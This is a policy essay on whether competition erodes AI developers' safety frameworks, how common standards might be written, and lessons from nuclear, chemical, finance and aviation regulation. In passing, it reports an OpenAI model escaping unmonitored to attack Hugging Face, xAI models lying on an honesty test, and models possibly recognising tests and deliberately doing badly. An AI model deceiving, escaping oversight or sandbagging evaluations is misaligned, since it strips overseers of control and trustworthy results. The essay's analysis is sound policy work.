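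| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Yes |
| Google, version 3.1 | Offer a similarly capable model with few safeguards | Count its own model as adding little risk | Not as a condition of making the comparison |

If OpenAI keeps its word, the public will know when competition has weakened its safeguards. Google could weaken its safeguards for the same reason through a routine risk assessment, and outsiders might not be able to tell that decision from one based on the model alone.

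Each clause is reasonable when considered for one company at a time. If a would-be attacker can already use an unprotected model, filters on another model of the same quality do little good. But suppose three companies reason this way in turn. The first releases a model with weak filters. The second cites that model and weakens its own filters, and the third cites both. Each can say it added little risk, but an attacker now has three models to choose from, and anyone who later wants the filters restored has to persuade three companies. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would slow this process, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards as long as they stayed stronger than a rival's.

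Google has given a better reason for comparing itself with others, which is that one company's security protections do much less good if the rest of the field lacks them. In its February 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) called security "a collective-action problem" and asked for common industry standards. An earlier version of its framework said that whether Google adopted the protocols might depend on whether other companies did. The current version's overview omits that warning, but its rules on accepting risk still include the comparison with rivals.

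The clauses show that large companies expect competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but not how often the companies have weakened them in response.

### Disputed releases

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, collected several cases in which companies released models in apparent conflict with their own rules. The group campaigns for stricter oversight, so it describes the cases as a critic, but they are specific enough to compare.

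In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replied that dishonesty could be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

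In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It first said its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then said it had done further evaluations. A week later, it published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

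Google's April framework improved overall, but it appears to loosen the rule at the centre of that dispute. Google now has to do another full assessment of a new version of a model only if performance has risen materially and the company also believes the increase could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. The added condition could save engineers from repeating pointless tests, but it also gives Google more room to decide that a large jump in ability needs no new assessment.

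These cases fit the idea that companies bend their rules when a product is ready, as does OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the company called its own wording ambiguous. But none of the cases includes evidence of what the companies' staff were thinking. A company might release a coding model because a rival was about to release one, because it thought the test was irrelevant, or because nobody had checked the framework.

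### What the scorecards measure

Studies that score many companies at once could show whether the problem is widespread. The earliest commitments available to score were those that sixteen companies made to the White House, beginning in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

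Some of the zeros may reflect nondisclosure, because the study could credit only what companies made public, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. Competition at the frontier can hardly explain the scores of Adobe, IBM and Salesforce, which also signed but weren't trying to build the most capable models.

The Seoul commitments offer a simpler test, because each company had to publish a framework by February 2025. Six signatories still had none that December. xAI met the deadline only with a draft that Gallagher says was mostly placeholders, and published a fuller version six months later. The number of published frameworks doesn't show whether companies follow them. But a few people can write a framework in a few weeks without delaying a model, so competition is a weak excuse for not having one.

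The latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute comes closer to measuring change over time. More companies' grades fell than rose, as one would expect if competition were weakening safety. But the index has no comparison group of AI companies without rivals, so it can't show what caused the decline.

### Pressure, disagreement or neglect

Weak safety practices can have at least three causes. A company may want to do more but fear falling behind competitors. It may believe that the risk is small or that a safeguard doesn't work. Or it may not care enough to take even cheap, uncontroversial precautions.

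Competitive pressure, honest disagreement and neglect should each leave different evidence. Competitive pressure should mainly affect measures that take time or computing power, and it should ease when a company has a lead or when a law also binds its rivals. If companies honestly disagree, each should be stricter than the others in some areas, for example one on cyberattacks and another on biology, and be able to explain why. Neglect should lead to missed deadlines and unfinished paperwork.

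Competition best explains why Anthropic stopped promising some future safeguards, because Karnofsky thought they would have required a pause in AI development. The company kept the safeguards it already had in place.

Disagreement explains some of the differences in what frameworks cover better than competition does, because competition alone wouldn't lead companies in the same market to make opposite choices. OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's policy has none, even though all three sell coding models to many of the same customers. Anthropic removed its earlier references to cyber operations without giving a reason, and Williams and Freund guessed that it no longer thought them likely to cause a catastrophe. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI, according to Fortune, made tests for disinformation voluntary in 2025.

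Neglect explains the missing Seoul frameworks and xAI's placeholders better than competition does. It may also explain why most companies' frameworks don't provide for an internal auditor. Several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that they could have done the work earlier. Some apparent signs of neglect are hard to interpret. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remained.

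The causes can also combine. A company facing the pressure Karnofsky described, to find that its models fall below a threshold that would be expensive to cross, might sincerely come to believe that the risk was low. Outsiders would then see an honest disagreement that competition had helped to create. The most useful evidence would be internal records of release decisions, especially when safety staff asked for more time. Embedded evaluators might eventually see such records, but companies have published very few.

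The right remedy depends on why a company weakened its safety rules. A common rule is most clearly useful against competitive pressure, since careful companies would welcome not having to act alone. For neglect, a deadline and some embarrassment may be enough. Honest disagreement is harder to address, and better tests would help more than a common standard, which could force every company to adopt its writers' view if it were written too early.

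### OpenAI slows down

Competition does not always stop companies from voluntarily delaying a model. OpenAI delayed Astra, a model it was preparing for release, in August 2026 after discovering that the model might be able to find unknown software flaws and build attacks on them without human guidance. *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 8 August 2026) reported that the company had paused some work on the model and put off its wider release.

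Ten days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* connected the slowdown to Astra and to the attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was shifting resources towards safety. The company had paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare its newest models for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had also begun requiring a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs, which is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity.

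The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, explains that the percentage varies between tasks and applies only to monitored computing, so the cost to the whole company is smaller. If half of OpenAI's computing needed monitoring, for example, its total computing cost would rise by about 10%, which would still be a large expense for a company already losing billions of dollars.

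OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to hurry. According to the same report, its revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was above $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI wasn't catching up. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon, but that the pause would affect later ones.

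Sceptics suggested that the announcement was marketing, or that safety could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders couldn't rule out either possibility. OpenAI also had reasons for caution besides its framework. Its models had just attacked another company. It had also seen the government freeze Anthropic's models in June, and a company may slow down voluntarily to avoid such an order.

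Even so, the framework seems to have had some effect. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack, which required stronger safeguards. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the company planned to release Astra broadly soon, but would give only a limited group of testers its full power. Anthropic had made a similar choice when it sold the same model to everyone as Fable and to vetted users as Mythos.

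Restricting access in this way costs a company much less than withholding a model, because it can still sell a filtered version to nearly all its customers and gives up only the revenue from the most dangerous uses. Companies can take this kind of precaution, or pause for a few weeks, despite competition. Anthropic, for example, also delayed training its next model by six weeks. Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause may be too short to prove him wrong, and no company has yet held back its best model for many months while rivals released theirs.

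The Hugging Face attack also shows that a company can be careless without pressure from rivals. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. A common standard that required monitoring might have prevented the attack, though not for the reason Bores gives. It would have corrected a mistake about risk that OpenAI could have avoided without falling behind its rivals.

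OpenAI announced in the same month that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. The old thresholds may be out of date, but a company that rewrites a rule just as the rule begins to cost it money should expect suspicion. It will be easy to check whether the new text still requires a model as capable as Astra to have the stronger safeguards before release, even if a competitor has already released something similar without them.

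## Can a common standard be written now, and in how much detail?

OpenAI can replace its thresholds as soon as it has written new ones. If a legislature had copied OpenAI's 2023 thresholds into law, every developer would have to follow them until the legislature amended the law. A vaguer law would last longer but might give inspectors little to check. This trade-off is worse for some kinds of requirements than for others.

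### Four ways to write the same rule

Suppose a legislature wants to keep AI models from helping people make biological weapons. It could require companies to adopt a specific safety measure, achieve a set result, follow a process, or argue convincingly that the risk is low.

| Kind of rule | Example | What an inspector could check | How a company could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed measure | Run a filter on every conversation | Whether the filter is on, and for which users | Run a filter so weak that it rarely blocks anything |
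| Required result | Hired attackers must fail to get dangerous help in 99% of attempts | Whether the inspector's own attackers do better | Train the filter on the questions in the test |
| Required process | Have biologists test each model and an executive sign the results | Contracts, dates, records and signatures | Run the tests, file the results and ignore them |
| Convincing argument | Show that the model won't make an attack significantly more likely | Whether the evidence supports each step | Write a long document that assumes its conclusion |

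Compliance is easiest to inspect when a standard prescribes a specific measure. If a rule had required filters on every conversation, Anthropic would have clearly breached it by failing to filter its contractors' conversations, and an inspector with the logs could have seen this without knowing any biology. But the rule would also require filters from a developer that has removed the dangerous knowledge from its model, for which they may not be the right safeguard.

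A standard can require a result and leave the method to the company, but the required number has to correspond to real protection. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. To lower that chance to 1%, the safeguards would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts, and an inspector would need roughly 30,000 attempts without a single success to be 95% confident that they did. Software can make that many attempts, but skilled human testers can't. Real attempts also aren't independent, since a person who finds one working jailbreak can use it again. The most important result is the number of actual attacks, but nobody can set a limit on that and then wait to see whether companies meet it.

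A process rule such as "have biologists test the model" still makes sense when the tests change. But an inspector who checks that a company followed the rule learns little about how dangerous the model is. For example, an inspector could confirm that biologists had graded Anthropic's September model without learning whether their median grade, 2 out of 4, means the model is safe.

Engineers call the fourth kind a safety case. Google defines it as "an assessable argument" that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and requires one when a model reaches its critical threshold. For a model with filters, the argument might have four steps: the model could help someone make a weapon, but the filters stop nearly all such help; few people can get around the filters; the company catches those who do; and no one can steal the weights and run the model unfiltered. An inspector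 can challenge any step, for instance by asking which users the filters don't cover. That question would have exposed the contractor problem even if no rule-writer had thought of contractors.

The drawback is that the inspector has to understand the system nearly as well as the company does, and two good inspectors might disagree. Karnofsky would accept this. If governments wanted to keep the risks low, he would propose an approach inspired by American drug regulation, in which every developer's case must address certain topics but developers can choose how to make it.

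These kinds of rule can also work together. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument. The things it says this argument will probably need include a restriction on the model's behaviour that people can't reliably get around, and protection against opportunistic theft, such as central control over which outside applications and software updates staff can install. A legislature could make the protection against theft a prescribed measure now.

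### The numbers Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's experience with its first policy is the best evidence that it is too early for detail. The policy set numerical rules for the company's own tests. One was to use 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities. Another was a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a capability threshold, meant to ensure that the company had warning before a model gained a dangerous ability. The buffer was measured in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power.

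Anthropic removed both numbers in October 2024, thirteen months after it adopted them. It had found that new research could make specific methods outdated, and it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The problem with the 1% rule is that a team could use the full 1% on a poor method and learn less than a team that used much less on a good one.

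Anthropic replaced the numbers with an instruction to its testers to match the effort they would expect from an adversary and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results. The new rule is closer to what matters but harder to check, because an inspector has to judge what terrorists would try instead of comparing the 1% with a computing bill.

In the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. A legislature moves more slowly than a board. Anthropic also decided that it had set one threshold too low. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. By 2024 the company believed that this ability didn't need them at the level it had first considered, so reaching the threshold now led to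 more testing instead. A law based on the first version would still have required every developer to adopt the stronger safeguards at the original threshold.

Two years later, the wording is still changing. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In May it rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In version 3.4 of its framework, the company says that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the tests or safeguards that future models will need, and that fixed lists of controls for such models proved "overly rigid".

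Anthropic's record with its own rules is stronger evidence than its opinion of rigid rules, because it benefits from flexible ones but adopted its own without being forced to by a competitor or regulator. That record supports delaying a common standard more for some risks than for others. None of the four revisions since February lists a change to the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic can still describe the protections for that threshold as a list because they are already in place. The wording that keeps changing concerns abilities that models are only now approaching.

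Formal standards bodies are also slow. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards organisations, to write technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft standard, on quality management, didn't reach public comment until October 2025. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, partly because the standards weren't ready. At the end of 2025 none of the standards had legal effect. They cover uses such as hiring software, and should be easier to write than standards for pandemic risks from AI.

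The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models took only about ten months to draft, probably in part because it leaves the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, to each company. A standard that settled that question could take as long as other standards have.

### What developers already share

One argument that a standard could be written now is that the companies' frameworks already have much in common. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include safeguards on release, and most set capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports on setting thresholds, testing models and choosing safeguards, and Google cites them among the work that informed its framework.

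In January 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, also published a second draft of guidance on preventing the misuse of AI models, with advice specific to biological and chemical weapons. A year later CAISI published draft practices for running automated benchmark tests. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a score at which a model would be considered too dangerous to release.

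The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has gone furthest in one respect, because companies can already obtain certificates for its standard ISO 42001. The standard covers how an organisation of any kind manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists ISO 42001 and the US standards institute's risk management framework among its influences. But ISO 42001 is a process standard, so a company could earn the certificate without anyone testing whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon such as anthrax.

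Even so, ISO 42001 requires routine internal audits, which most company frameworks lack. Lawmakers could copy that requirement without waiting for better tests of AI models.

Most of this agreement is about which headings to include. Developers may not agree on what belongs under each one, and comparing their thresholds for biological weapons is a good way to check.

### Three thresholds for one danger

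OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. High is the closest match to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, and Google's closest match is its first critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| | Anthropic, known weapons | OpenAI, High | Google, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
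| **Who gets the help** | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | "Novices" with basic relevant training | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| **What it helps them do** | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it | Create a known chemical or biological threat | Cause more harm in Google's reference scenarios |
| **Compared with what** | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
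| **How bad the harm must be** | Potentially "catastrophic", with no figure | No figure in the threshold itself | "Severe", with no figure |
| **What the company then does** | Maintains its ASL-3 protections | Requires strong safeguards before release | Adds a safety case to its risk assessment |

The three thresholds are based on roughly the same fear, and many models would fall on the same side of all of them. But read literally, they can classify the same model differently.

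| A model that can help... | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biology graduate grow a known pathogen, but not spread it | Not crossed | Crossed | Unclear |
| Three trained virologists with little money make and release a known pathogen | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed, if the harm would be severe |
| A science graduate build a radiological bomb | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed, if the harm would be severe |

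Anthropic and OpenAI define the people they worry about by their training, and Google by their resources. Anthropic's wording requires that the person be able to use the weapon as well as create it, while OpenAI's requires only creating it. A company that wanted to avoid a threshold could use any of these differences to argue that its model hasn't reached it.

Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" could mean that the possible attack must be severe or that the added expected harm must be. Suppose that "severe" means at least 1,000 deaths, and that a model adds one chance in a thousand of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The attack would be severe, but the added expected harm would be 100 deaths, which is below the threshold. Google also has a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would be "significant but not severe". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety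 & Security Report* (2026) assesses its model against both levels, so someone at the company has to decide where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

Frameworks with nearly the same wording can still set different thresholds. OpenAI uses almost the same sentence to describe "High" in its own framework and "Tier 2" in the one it wrote for regulators. But its own framework concerns harm to thousands of people or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, while the regulatory one includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as severe only under the regulatory framework.

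Companies also have to decide what to do when they aren't sure whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI has treated models as past one when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. It did so for cyberattacks this year, announcing that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new model. Anthropic takes a similar approach to known weapons. A developer that waited for proof could adopt the same threshold but not treat a model as past it until a year later.

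The two companies' thresholds differ more for more dangerous models. Anthropic's higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could lead the work. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers new threats too, but a model can also reach it by producing a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish without human help.

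If a model connected to laboratory robots could make smallpox on its own, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would plan to maintain its existing protections, because smallpox is a known weapon. Google has no higher biological level for the model to reach.

A committee could resolve most of these disagreements without new science. It could decide whose help matters, what to compare it with, whether the person must be able to use the weapon, and what to assume when the evidence is unclear. It could base a common threshold for known weapons on the three that exist. But none of the three companies' frameworks includes a test score that shows when a model has crossed the threshold, so the committee couldn't take one from them.

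### The same blind spot for everyone

Even if the science were better, a shared method would still be open to the objection that developers who all use the same flawed test will all fail to detect the same problems.

One of OpenAI's current practices could become such a mistake if a common standard copied it. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests, because biological weapons could do more damage, and uses the results as an indicator for chemical weapons too. That may be a sensible way for one company to save effort, but under a common standard every developer could miss the danger in a model that was unusually good at chemistry and mediocre at biology. Another worry is that models may recognise a test. Google DeepMind's October report examines whether its model noticed that it was being tested and deliberately did badly. A single official test, used for years and discussed widely online,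 would be easier for a model to recognise than a dozen private ones.

The objection is weaker than it first appears, because an attacker needs only one unprotected model. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If they use separate methods whose failures are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is only 0.03%, but the chance that at least one misses it is 67%. If they share one method, both chances are 20%, so the shared method is safer in this example.

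But if the companies tell each other what they find, any one of them can warn the other four, and a danger goes undetected only if all five miss it. Variety is therefore very valuable when developers share their findings, but without sharing it can be worse than uniformity. The benefit of variety would be smaller in practice than in this example, because researchers at different companies read the same papers and their methods overlap more than the example assumes.

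Supporters of a common standard reply that it sets only a minimum, so a company that has to run one shared test can still run ten of its own. That is true in principle, but testers have limited time, and a company that has passed the official test may see little reason to pay for others. After an accident, its lawyers would also rather point to the official test than explain an unofficial one that had given a warning. A standard could address this by requiring each developer to add at least one method of its own and to report anything dangerous that the shared test missed.

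### Starting general and hardening

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the level of detail in requirements should change over time. A principle might be that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require tests under a named protocol. Rules are more certain than principles and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they adapt less well, so they go out of date, and they encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting with principles, having regulators watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. Schuett and colleagues expect that the requirements should then become more specific.

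Schuett and colleagues' advice depends on three assumptions: that people understand the risks poorly and the risks are changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. In late 2026, these assumptions hold better in some areas than others. They still hold for loss of control. They hold less well for known biological weapons, because Anthropic has run filters against them since May 2025 and three leading developers have similar thresholds, and they hardly apply to internal auditing. The advice allows for this, because Schuett and colleagues expect the right level of detail to differ between requirements.

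A common standard written now could be detailed about governance and fairly specific about known weapons, while requiring only a convincing argument on new weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anyone who says the science is or isn't mature enough for a standard should specify which of these areas they mean.

A legislature could easily adopt broad principles and neglect the second part of the recommendation, close supervision. The result would be something like California's law, under which a company can cover each required topic with a thin answer. Rules also won't become more specific on their own. Anthropic's policy has mostly moved from specific controls to general arguments, although the company hopes its recommendations for the industry will become "increasingly specific over time". It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers have to make a safety argument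 and which arguments are good enough.

Such a body would be well placed to decide which safety measures should become rules. After reading safety cases from several developers, it could see which measures all the convincing ones relied on. If they all relied on filters that covered contractors as well as customers, it could require such filters, with an exception for developers who showed that they had reached the same level of safety another way.

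Setting numbers requires more caution, but a legislature could let the regulator set them in a schedule that expires every year unless renewed, rather than fixing them for a decade or leaving them out. Under such a schedule, Anthropic's 1% rule would have come up for renewal in September 2024, a month before the company dropped it.

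## What common safety standards did in other industries

Other industries have had common safety standards for decades, long enough for researchers to measure some of the results. Hassabis's plan for AI borrows from FINRA, and Amodei's from the FAA. The nuclear and chemical industries each set up their own programme after an accident turned the public against them, and the programmes worked very differently.

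### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the companies that owned America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects their plants. No law required this, but the owners feared that another accident anywhere would close every plant. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that each company was "a hostage of every other licensee". The best-known history of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this idea.

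Insurance gave nuclear plants another reason to join INPO. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, points out that the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, in effect makes the plants insure each other. He says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

According to Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012), teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) examine a plant's equipment, procedures, staff and management. The teams include people who work at other companies' plants. By 2010 INPO had done more than 1,200 reviews, about one per plant every two years. At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives how their plants ranked. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment".

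At first INPO sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and concluded that the inspectors were holding back criticism because chief executives were nervous about what the reports might reveal. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. According to James Ellis, who later ran INPO, people discussed problems more openly after the change.

Embarrassment wasn't always enough. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO found that managers weren't enforcing proper standards, and a year later it found serious problems again. A stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive didn't solve them. INPO then formed an industry panel, which criticised the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted, and the plant became safer and more reliable.

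The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) that INPO has no legal authority over its members. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", can shut a plant down. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

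Unplanned shutdowns became rarer after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. Plants also ran more of the time. Their combined output rose from less than half of the maximum in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the commission also changed its oversight, companies merged, and state regulators began to reward reliable plants. The whole industry joined INPO, so researchers also can't compare members with non-members.

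Nuclear companies also had less to gain from taking risks than most companies do, because regulators set their prices. Taylor and Wolak worried that this was changing as more plants sold power on open markets, where the price was usually about $55 a megawatt-hour but could briefly reach $3,000. A large 1,000-megawatt plant with running costs of $15 a megawatt-hour would normally earn $40,000 an hour above those costs, but almost $3 million an hour at the peak price. A manager would then have a strong reason to put off repairing a suspect valve.

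Fear of a ruinous accident doesn't always make a nuclear industry careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, officials and companies in Japan followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the chemical industry as a whole, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

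The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They told companies to keep reducing waste and pollution but didn't say by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could therefore comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called its enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

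King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They could do this because factories had to report their toxic emissions to the federal government. Their sample included 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and type, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level.

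Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they are more confident that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. They warn that members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more fully.

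Over the same period, the whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half. The association could have truthfully presented that figure as progress under Responsible Care, and only the comparison with non-members showed that they, not the members, had improved faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to improve companies outside it, by drawing critics' attention to them.

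A heavy polluter had good reasons to join a trade association's programme. After an accident, it could tell a court that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders couldn't easily tell it from a careful member. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a comparison of four such programmes, covering more than 4,000 companies. Dirtier companies tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner companies tended to join another. The programmes that had expelled members didn't attract polluters. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, but the explanation makes sense, since a company that joins to appear careful won't want to risk being publicly expelled.

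Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but accidents fell under both estimates. The programme may have done better on accidents because an explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution.

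King and Lenox had hoped that outside checks would fix the programme, and from 2005 the association required them. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. These results suggest that external audits do not make a weak standard effective. If a code sets no target for pollution, an auditor can confirm that a company has a plan to reduce it but has little basis for failing a company whose plan achieves nothing.

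The programme did protect the industry's reputation with investors, even though it hadn't made its members cut pollution any faster. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King examined how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. One company's accident lowered the others' share prices more after Bhopal than before it, but the effect shrank once Responsible Care began.

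### Stockbroking

FINRA has the enforcement power that Responsible Care lacked. According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), brokerage firms must join FINRA to trade securities. FINRA inspects them, fines them and can ban them from the business. Firms can appeal its decisions to the SEC and then to the courts. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

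FINRA can also change its rules quickly. Minor changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need approval in advance, which often takes a few months. Thomas thinks a similar body could keep pace with AI much better than Congress can.

These powers haven't prevented serious failures. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police those dealers, had to give people from outside the industry a majority on its board after the SEC took action against it in 1996. Bernard Madoff, whose firm was also a member, ran an enormous fraud for years, and neither FINRA nor the SEC caught it before he confessed in 2008.

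FINRA's public majority may not last. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold most of the seats again. The request suggests that AI companies might try to undo the independent majority in Hassabis's plan.

Official reviews have mostly examined how well the SEC supervises FINRA. InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra* reported that GAO had studied 69 of the SEC's reviews and found them less rigorous than they should be. The SEC was judging itself by tasks, such as holding meetings, when it should have been looking at results. It adopted new goals in 2022 and, according to GAO's *Securities Regulation*, later reported meeting them. One goal concerned how many of the SEC's findings FINRA agreed to act on. That is a better measure than counting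 meetings, but it doesn't show whether investors lose less money to fraud.

### Aircraft

An American manufacturer can't sell a new airliner for passenger service until the FAA certifies the design. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any official could, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

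Kierans and colleagues describe DO-178C, an aviation software standard that requires developers to document their work at every stage so that the FAA can audit it. They argue that such rules have helped innovation by making companies less uncertain about liability. American passenger airlines also went without a major crash between February 2009 and January 2025.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft nevertheless crashed abroad in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a single faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The software worked as Boeing had designed it, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

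In September 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA and from pilots, and that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns. It also described the pressure on Boeing to catch up with a new Airbus model. Three months later, Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who check designs on its behalf.

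The Boeing case shows that a common standard with a government licence doesn't remove competitive pressure if the agency relies on the company's own account of its product. Boeing and Airbus both had to meet strict rules, but Boeing still had a commercial reason to make MCAS look like a minor feature. An AI agency that relied on developers' staff for its tests would have the same weakness.

### What made the difference

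The four cases differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they suggest which conditions matter.

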